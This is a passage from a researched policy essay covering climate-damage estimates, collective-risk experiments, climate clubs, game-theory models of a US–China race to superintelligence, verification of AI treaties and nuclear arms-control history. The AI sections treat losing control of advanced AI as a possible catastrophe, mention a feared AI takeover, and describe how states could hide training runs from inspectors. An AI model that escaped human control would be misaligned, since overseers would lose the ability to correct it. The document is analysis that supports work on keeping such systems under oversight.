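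The researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They had already published a corrected version, which they planned to resubmit for review. The corrected version lowers the estimated loss after 26 years from 19 to 17 per cent and widens the range of uncertainty. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that it still leaves out many of the links between regions. The Potsdam institute maintains in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that the damage up to mid-century outweighs the cost of cutting emissions.

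Other new work raises the estimates. In November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner found in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* that allowing for seasonal differences adds about 16 per cent to the damage economists project for mid-century. According to Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, a report by several climate research bodies concludes that earlier studies substantially underestimated the social cost of carbon.

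A government can therefore find a respectable estimate to support almost any policy, and Curtin complains that the American figure seems to change with the president. But uncertainty is a poor reason to treat the damage as zero. Bilal and Känzig cite an average cost of $80 per tonne for decarbonisation policies. If American officials think the domestic cost of carbon is either $22 per tonne, the conventional figure, or $226, then cutting a tonne for $80 is worthwhile as long as they give the higher figure at least about a 28 per cent chance of being right.

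### Cheap power, clean air and energy security

The top row of the table for the United States and Europe does not depend on any of these estimates. Decarbonising 23 per cent of the economy pays even if warming does no harm, because some clean electricity and transport already costs no more than the alternative. The cost estimates date from 2021, and solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper since, so the share may now be higher. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91 per cent of the renewable capacity that opened in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant could. That comparison leaves out the cost of some of the batteries and power lines a country needs once it relies heavily on solar and wind power.

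Burning less coal also makes the air cleaner, and most of that benefit stays in the country that makes the cut. In the ten-country example, if each tonne cut also prevented $35 of illness at home, every country would gain $55 from a cut that cost $50, and none would need a treaty. In 2014 Ian Parry and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund calculated what carbon price the twenty largest emitters should charge for domestic reasons alone. The average was about $57 per tonne, mostly because of deaths from coal smoke. But a government can also clean the air by fitting filters to its coal plants, which doesn't reduce their CO2 emissions.

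Countries that import oil and gas also have a security motive. A supplier can stop oil deliveries within days, whereas solar panels keep working even if China, which makes most of them, refuses to sell any more. But security can also favour coal in China and India, which have plenty of their own. The success of solar power and electric cars abroad threatens oil exporters.

Cheap technology also spreads between countries. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, points out that when a rich country pays to make clean technology cheaper, it helps poorer countries decarbonise too. Those countries then cut emissions because it saves them money, so nobody has to check whether they are keeping a promise.

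These motives support the view that national interest calls for restraint, but only up to a point. They are strongest for electricity and cars. The last emissions cost far more to cut, and Bilal and Känzig estimate that removing CO2 directly from the air costs more than $240 per tonne.

### Two experiments on collective risk

Economists can't rerun the Paris negotiations with different payoffs, but they can test whether people cooperate when money is at stake. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which people played in groups of six and started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group collected €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing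 that money, depending on the group.

At a risk of 90 per cent, players in a group that shares the cost equally keep €20 each, while those in a group that pays nothing keep €4 each on average, but only half of the groups reached the target. At 50 per cent, players keep the same amount on average either way, and one group in ten reached the target. At 10 per cent, players keep more on average by paying nothing, and no group reached the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the game with starting sums from €20 to €60 and concluded that inequality led players to share the effort unfairly.

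Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether it matters if players know exactly where the danger begins. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, every member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. The students could propose targets and make pledges before buying, but the pledges were not binding.

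| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

The students' incentives explain the difference. When everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the group is about to reach it exactly, a student who holds back an expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary benefit, but the chip costs €1. It is worth €2 to the group as a whole. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma, while uncertainty about the size of the loss does not.

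With these sums of money, buying the last chip is no longer worthwhile once the possible thresholds span more than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg confirmed that groups should and do cooperate when uncertainty about the threshold is small, and fail to when it is large.

A known threshold in the real climate could have a similar effect on China or the United States. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that each emits so much that its own cuts could decide whether the world crosses the threshold. Scientists are far from locating tipping points precisely, as the dispute over the Atlantic circulation shows. The Paris limit of 1.5°C is not such a threshold, because governments chose it and passing it need not cause a sudden change. Still, people who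 face an uncertain threshold contribute more than people who face none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

Experiments with students playing for about €30 cannot show what a Chinese or American president will do. The students started with equal sums, had no voters to answer to and finished in one session, while governments differ in wealth and meet again every year. The experiments are more useful for testing the idea that states fail to cooperate because they do not understand the danger. The students knew the exact odds, had no reason to doubt them and saw each other's pledges before they paid, but they failed to cooperate when the threshold was uncertain.

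Barrett and Dannenberg inferred that countries would propose smaller total emissions cuts than they need, pledge less than their fair share of that total, and then do less than they pledged. Governments' pledges and policies have fit this pattern so far. Ordinary free riding would produce much the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence for their explanation.

### Border charges and climate clubs

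If a country gains too little from cutting emissions to do so on its own, other countries can make it costly not to cut. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2024) compare two ways to do this through trade. A carbon border tax charges importers for the emissions from making their goods. In a climate club, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, members agree to cut emissions and put tariffs on goods from countries that stay out.

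In January 2026, the European Union began charging for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of CO2 and the European carbon price is €75 per tonne of CO2. The full charge on a tonne of steel is €150, but if the producer has paid €25 per tonne of CO2 at home, the charge falls to €100. The exporting country's government can therefore raise its own carbon price and collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. The charge is small at first because European producers receive many of their emission permits free until 2034.

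A border charge also affects only the goods that a country sells to Europe, so a steelmaker can send its cleanest steel there and sell the rest elsewhere. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find that border taxes do little to reduce world emissions, whereas a climate club could achieve between a third and two-thirds of the ideal reduction, depending on which countries start it.

The club works better because its penalty can be larger than the gain from free riding. Suppose a country would have to spend $5 billion a year to meet the club's standard, and would gain $2 billion from the warming this avoids. Staying out would save it a net $3 billion. But if it sells $200 billion of goods a year to the members, and a 2 per cent tariff on those goods costs it $4 billion, it is better off joining.

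The tariff also raises prices for members' own consumers, and a large outsider can retaliate. Barrett therefore warned in 2008 that powerful trade penalties may not be credible, and that other countries may not accept them as legitimate. The United States would be the hardest case, since its government rejects net zero and few countries could afford a trade war with it. The Climate Club that the G7 launched in 2022 has no penalties for outsiders, so it does not test Nordhaus's idea. Trade restrictions did help protect the ozone layer, although replacing a few chemicals was much cheaper than replacing fossil fuels.

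Technical standards can sometimes achieve the same result without a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of MARPOL, a treaty that reduced oil pollution by setting standards for tankers. As more countries adopted the standards, the remaining countries gained more by adopting them too. Barrett also suggested addressing climate change through separate agreements, such as one for each greenhouse gas, so that governments could enforce each one differently.

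## What each state gains by racing to superintelligence

A state in an AI race may fear both losing to a rival and losing control of the AI it builds. Several researchers have used game theory to work out which fear should guide a government that cares only about its own country. Most find that such a government should sometimes stop racing, but only if it thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than a rival's victory, and usually only if it can tell whether the rival has stopped too.

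### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skipping precautions. Suppose that recklessness can affect the result as much as skill, that no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, and that each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Two teams then give up half of their precautions, which makes a disaster 50 per cent likely. With five teams, the risk is 80 per cent. If two teams think a rival's success would be only half as bad as a disaster, they take every precaution. If they think it would be just as bad, but know both teams' skill, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because the leader skips precautions whenever the other team is close behind.

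### When a selfish state would pause

Roussel and colleagues simplify the choice to racing or pausing. They also allow a catastrophe to be far worse than a complete defeat, whereas Armstrong and colleagues valued the two equally. The Roussel model has two states, a leader and a follower, and four quantities.

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth. At zero the two states are level.
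- The winner's advantage, W, is what a state loses by coming second. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. Both states suffer it.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, even a small head start almost decides the race.

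If the winner paused, its superintelligence is safe. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues draw from surveys of AI researchers. Writing *s* for a state's own safety and *r* for its rival's, each 1 for pausing and 0.85 for racing, a state can expect

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − W) − (1 − *r*)C].

When both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ sets how uncertain the outcome is for a given lead. If one state races while its rival pauses, Δ shifts by 0.15 in the racing state's favour. If the states start level and σ is 0.1, racing alone therefore raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

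The table gives a state's payoffs when the two are level, W is 1, σ is 0.1 and C is 3.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.33, which is less than the 0.50 from pausing together. Each state would rather pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so this is a trust game. If C were 1 instead of 3, racing alone would be worth 0.57, more than pausing together, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

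One can calculate the value of C above which a state prefers to pause, without filling in a table for each value. Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ.

- If the rival pauses, the threshold is (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1.
- If the rival races, the threshold is (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × R − 1.

R differs between the leader and the follower, so there are four thresholds. Where C lies among them determines which of four outcomes is possible: both states race, both pause, both race or both pause depending on trust, or the leader pauses while the follower races.

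| Gap | W | σ | Both race if C is below | In between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | Trust decides | 8.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Trust decides | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Trust decides | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | Trust decides | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | Leader pauses, follower races | 3.6 |

A number such as 8.9 corresponds to a judgement officials could make about how bad a safe defeat would be compared with a catastrophe. When W is 1, a government that considers defeat half as bad has a C of 1, and two evenly matched states with that view would race. If both consider defeat a quarter as bad, C is 3, and whether they raced would depend on trust. If both consider it a tenth as bad, C is 9, and they would pause whatever they expected of each other.

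How much states need to trust each other also depends on C. In the first row of the table, a state with a C of 2 will pause only if it is about 79 per cent sure that its rival will too. At a C of 3 it has to be 48 per cent sure, and at a C of 6 only 13 per cent.

Greater uncertainty favours pausing because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage, and a smaller prize favours it because there is less to gain by winning. A leader that is 0.2 ahead has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause, so it has little reason to take risks. The follower's chance is 12 per cent if both pause but 38 per cent if it alone races, so it is tempted to cheat until C reaches 3.6. Above that, both pause whether or not they trust each other. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, trust matters only while the gap is less than about 0.13.

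The United States' lead over China in AI may well be small enough for trust to matter. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### Weaknesses of the model

A moratorium ordinarily means that nobody builds superintelligence. In the model, a state that pauses keeps developing it, but more slowly and without risk, and one of the two states still wins. This makes a pause look too attractive to the leader. Suppose a joint pause instead left both states without superintelligence, an outcome each valued at half a safe win. The expected payoff for level states would still be 0.5, but a leader with a head start of 0.2 would give up an 88 per cent chance of winning. In the original model, this leader prefers a joint pause to racing alone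 however low C is, but under a real moratorium it would do so only if C were above about 2.2.

The figure of 15 per cent also determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds. For level states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, doubling the risk to 30 per cent raises the point above which both pause from 8.9 to 21, even though racing is then more dangerous. This is because racing also becomes so much faster that each state is more afraid to let its rival race alone. If the added risk brought no added speed, that point would fall to 3.1. The general pattern of the results is therefore more trustworthy than the numbers.

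Supporters of a race may also deny that going faster makes AI much more dangerous. Safety researchers need capable systems to study, and may need AI's help with the research, so slowing AI down could slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) answer in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before a more powerful one replaces it. This is a good reply unless most safety problems appear only in the last and most powerful systems.

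Roussel and colleagues assume that both governments agree about C, but if they disagree and the two states are level, the less worried government's choice determines whether both race. Suppose the United States and China are level, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, and that C is 1 for the United States and 3 for China. The United States races whatever China does. China would prefer a joint pause, but it races too, because it would have to value C above 8.9 to pause while the United States raced.

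In the model, the two states move only once, and the race ends when one of them wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might later build its own superintelligence carelessly, so everyone may still be in danger even if the winner builds one safely. They expect that a moratorium would be harder to achieve with more states.

The paper argues that people's estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. Public concern is weak evidence of what C is for a president or a general secretary. The advances that frighten people also make superintelligence look more attainable, which lowers σ in the model and makes a race more likely.

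### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a simpler model of two equal countries. The first to build artificial general intelligence receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. Each can develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate, and if either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of coming first. A country gains by accelerating alone if (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) is greater than *c*.

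Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 20 per cent. If both countries keep to the normal pace, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 84 − *c*, so it gains by accelerating if *c* is less than 24, and the two countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is more than 24, they are in a game that Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two stable outcomes as a trust game.

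However great the danger, a country whose rival accelerates does better by accelerating too. It expects 60 − *c* if it accelerates and 36 − *c* if it keeps to the normal pace, and *c*, the loss from the danger, is the same in both cases. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, only the winner's carelessness matters, so a state that pauses alone may still win and save everyone.

Despite this difference, restraint becomes possible under similar conditions in the two models. If *c* is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe with damage C, applying RAND's condition to Roussel and colleagues' figures for level states gives a threshold of about 2.1 instead of 1.6. The models differ on whether fear alone can end a race. That depends on whether a careful state can prevent a catastrophe by winning, which seems doubtful if a careless rival can finish its own system a few months later.

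*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the players deploy early, as if the risk did not exist, no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. A state might reason this way if it expected its rival's system to cause the disaster anyway, since waiting would then gain it nothing.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one succeeds. Cooperation is then easier if success is unlikely in any given round, because income from ordinary AI products matters more in the meantime. In the example above with *c* at 10, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 14 if the breakthrough comes. If the chance of a breakthrough is 10 per cent each round, cooperation holds as long as the normal pace earns at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50 per cent, it has to earn 14 more. Higher earnings at the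 normal pace are hard to reconcile with the AI industry, where the fastest companies seem to attract the most customers and investment. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that existential risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

A state may have options besides racing and holding back. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on making its AI systems more resilient and countering hostile uses of AI, whether or not it builds the most advanced AI first. Such measures would reduce W, because a country that can withstand a rival's AI loses less by coming second.

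### How much the winner would win

Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a year or more to be decisive, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They point out that a very advanced AI might easily defeat today's systems but be unable to defeat one only slightly behind it. If so, coming first would matter much less than being far ahead.

A large lead might be hard to get. Followers can train their own models on the answers of the leader's models, which is cheaper than making the original advance. They can also steal the leader's models. On a five-level security scale, where the highest level can keep out a powerful state's best hackers, people generally place AI companies at two or three, and reaching four or five would take much more than a few months. A rival that feared defeat might sabotage the leader's data centres. Even a country with far better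 AI might lack the factories to turn it quickly into drones and missiles.

One objection is that AI could improve too suddenly for rivals to copy, steal or sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that people would be most likely to lose control of AI if it improved that suddenly. That risk lowers the value of a fast race, but it doesn't show that W is low, because a country that kept control would still win everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their considerations is conclusive.

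A smaller prize would change the outcome as much as a greater fear of catastrophe would. If the prize, W, were 0.3 instead of 1, evenly matched states with σ at 0.1 could sustain a joint pause even if C were zero. They would need no trust once C exceeded about 2. Two governments could therefore agree to pause because they thought superintelligence was overrated as a weapon, even if neither worried much about losing control of it.

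*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Toby Ord's argument from the Manhattan Project, whose secrets Soviet spies obtained despite strict security. Ord concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader and leave it hardly any time for safety work. Leaks therefore weaken the case for racing, whether the aim is to dominate others or to get far enough ahead to slow down later.

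Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They lower the payoff for racing together to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. A state still never does worse by racing, since it gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races.

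They also argue that cooperation brings extra benefits, which would raise the payoff for holding back together above 3, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. Their argument needs both claims. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, but they think no government is in that situation.

American officials have spoken as if the United States and China were in a trust game. The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If the two countries are in such a game, Bessent's objection would disappear once China could show that it had paused.

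### How much inspection could achieve

Rivals can build trust by inspecting each other, even if the inspections are imperfect. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will keep an agreement, and inspectors would find a hidden project 60 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the state should raise its estimate to 52 per cent. A government that fears catastrophe more can accept weaker inspections. For evenly matched states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, 52 per cent is enough if C is 3, but if C is 2, inspectors would have to find hidden projects almost 90 per cent of the time.

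Inspection can deter cheating even in a prisoner's dilemma if it detects it early. When C is 1, a state gets 0.57 by racing alone, 0.50 if both pause and about 0.28 if both race. If inspectors catch a state cheating early enough for the other to resume racing on equal terms, the cheating state gets only about 0.28. A one-in-four chance of this is enough to make cheating worse than pausing. But a state caught after it has built superintelligence has nothing to fear from retaliation.

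### What inspectors could watch

Developers need algorithms, data and computer chips to build advanced AI. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. The number of calculations in a training run cannot exceed the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time they run. Inspectors who know where the chips are can therefore calculate the most computation anyone could have used for training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit the calculations used in training, track AI chips and monitor their use.

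*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify large data centres, which stand out mainly by their cooling equipment. But the data centres it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the chips. The 4.5 million chips without a known owner could fill 45 clusters of 100,000 chips each. Some are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a treaty would have to account for them.

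Governments could do better than Epoch AI by requiring owners to declare their chips and manufacturers to report new sales. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### Checking a rival's computers without seeing its secrets

An inspector cannot tell from a data centre's location whether it is training a superintelligence or running a chatbot. A state would be reluctant to let a rival look inside, because the same machines may hold military plans or a company's most valuable model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines whether states could check each other despite these obstacles.

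| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on superintelligence belongs in the third row. Harack and colleagues propose a procedure for it that would work roughly like this.

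1. A state trains or runs its AI in its own data centre. Trusted hardware there produces a short code that commits the state to the exact program and data it used without revealing them.
2. The state later sends an encrypted copy of the program and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers in the neutral centre check that the copy matches the code, so the state cannot substitute something harmless.
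4. They run the rival's tests on the copy and report only whether it broke the rules. Neither side sees the other's secrets, and the state being checked cannot prepare for tests it has not seen.

The hardware in the first step could be a security feature that some AI chips already have, or a separate device attached to the network. Adding new features to chips would take years, and a rival would find it very hard to check that those features did nothing else. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install separate devices within months, though nobody yet knows how much this would cost or how hard it would be at scale. Both sides would also have to inspect the machines and keep watching them for tampering.

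*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Anthropic, in which each could inspect the code and then run it on private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks regulators could use the method now for commercial AI. But the chips' security features were not designed to resist a great power's intelligence services, and he would not rely on them to protect state secrets against the United States or China.

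In Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals who know each other's abilities take more risks if they are closely matched. The procedure would also avoid this danger, because it would show each state whether the other was obeying the rules without showing how good its AI was. Ordinary inspectors who walked through a laboratory might learn both.

### What algorithmic progress and concealment could undo

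Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit on computing power. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and each year developers learn to do the same work with a third as many. After four years they would need about 1,200. If each chip with its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, the project's power demand would fall from 150 megawatts, the demand of a small city, to less than 2. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, counting only those labelled as data centres. Inspectors might manage to check that many. Below that size, they would have far more buildings to search, and the data centres would look more like ordinary buildings.

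Developers could also divide a training run among many small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that this would become easy and that algorithms would improve quickly, and still thought that states could verify rules for data centres. Their conclusion depends on applying the rules to small data centres as well as large ones. It may also depend on governments restricting the most powerful gaming chips, which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Such an agreement would be much more intrusive than one covering a few hundred large data centres.

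*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty banning research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Governments could close laboratories and interview scientists, but proving that nobody is working on an idea is much harder than counting chips. The treaty's designers thought it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but expected new methods of developing AI to make it less effective.

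A state could also try to hide a large project. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state could train advanced AI under the sea and how others might detect the heat and noise. It is unclear whether anyone could build such a site on the necessary scale. A state would probably find it easier to misreport what it does in a known data centre, so rivals would need to check the computing as well as the building. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements, though each side would then have to trust the monitoring AI.

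Harack wrote in April 2026 that serious efforts to build verification systems still "need to begin now". If the work takes five years from then, it will end in 2031, well after the date by which Christiano fears an AI takeover. A government can start tracking chips and testing the hardware on its own, before there is an agreement. If it waits until it is frightened enough to want a treaty, its inspectors will have more untracked chips to find and smaller projects to look for.

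## What states did about earlier shared dangers

Models of climate treaties and AI races rest on guesses about how governments behave, which can be roughly checked against history. Since 1945 states have eradicated smallpox, one of the deadliest human diseases, and stopped nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They have also built enough nuclear weapons to ruin every country, and in 2020 rich states reserved most of the first COVID-19 vaccines for themselves. Governments mostly cooperated when it was cheap and did not weaken them militarily. This record supports the view that restraint can serve the national interest more than it supports the hope that governments will put humanity first.

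### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and many people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities. International control of atomic weapons would have required the United States to give up its monopoly, and the Soviet Union to give up its chance of building a bomb and much of the secrecy that protected it from a stronger rival.

Some influential Americans were ready to give up their country's atomic monopoly, partly because they did not expect it to last. Two senior science officials warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). In March 1946 experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted a UN agency to own the world's uranium and run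 every plant that could help to make a bomb. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the agreement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, made its terms tougher. The Soviet Union would have to accept a survey of its resources first, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly an atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

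Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse sequence. States would destroy all their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The table shows why neither side could accept the other's sequence.

| If the agreement collapsed halfway | American order (survey first, bombs last) | Soviet order (bombs first) |
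|---|---|---|
| The United States would have | its bombs, and a survey of Soviet resources | no bombs, and little idea of what the Soviet Union was building |
| The Soviet Union would have | no bombs, and fewer secrets | a secret bomb project, and no American bombs to fear |

In public the two sides argued mostly about the veto. Time's *Atomic Age* reported that Baruch gave Gromyko three days to agree and ruled out any veto on punishments. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto hardly mattered, because nobody could punish a great power except by threatening war. Inspection was a more serious obstacle. According to Time's later summary, the Soviets objected that inspection could not be reconciled with national security.

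A different order of stages might have lowered the risk to each side. A State Department plan of December 1945 would have let the United States and the Soviet Union start one stage before finishing the previous one. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any single change would have saved the talks, since by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

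Realists can fairly cite this case as evidence for their view. People appealed to the shared interests of humanity when fear of the bomb was new and a terrible war had just ended, and their argument became official American policy, but neither the American nor the Soviet government would go first. Zaidi and Dafoe warn, though, that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

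### Test bans, non-proliferation and arms limits

States made more progress once they stopped trying to abolish nuclear weapons and looked for limits that suited the countries that had them. By the early 1960s, fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in the teeth of children in the countries that did the testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, in space and under water, where others could detect a test from far away. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year, so they left those tests out of the treaty and went on developing weapons.

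The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The nuclear powers gave up very little, because they kept their own bombs while making it harder for anyone else to get one. Other states gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of the bomb.

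Mutual vulnerability also made it easier for the superpowers to limit their own arsenals, starting with a 1972 agreement. A country that can destroy its enemy even after a surprise attack gains little from another thousand warheads, so it loses little by agreeing to a cap. Each side could also count most of the other's missile silos by satellite. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful in war. If there is none, a state would give up much more by accepting a cap on AI than the superpowers did by capping warheads.

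The last of these caps, the New START treaty, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

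China refuses to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times, while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each, by estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France. The dispute is about relative gains, since a common ceiling at New START's level would let China more than double its arsenal, while equal percentage cuts would keep it far behind.

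The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain too. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on how to improve the review process.

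On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and Putin said the declaration would not be binding. Trump said of nuclear weapons, "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

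The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, distrusted each other but kept some binding limit on their nuclear weapons for most of five decades. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. This is good evidence that restraint can serve the national interest. But the deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending, and the limits lapsed as China's arsenal grew. That fits the realist view that rivals keep agreements only while the terms reflect their relative power.

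### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, would drift up and destroy ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica.

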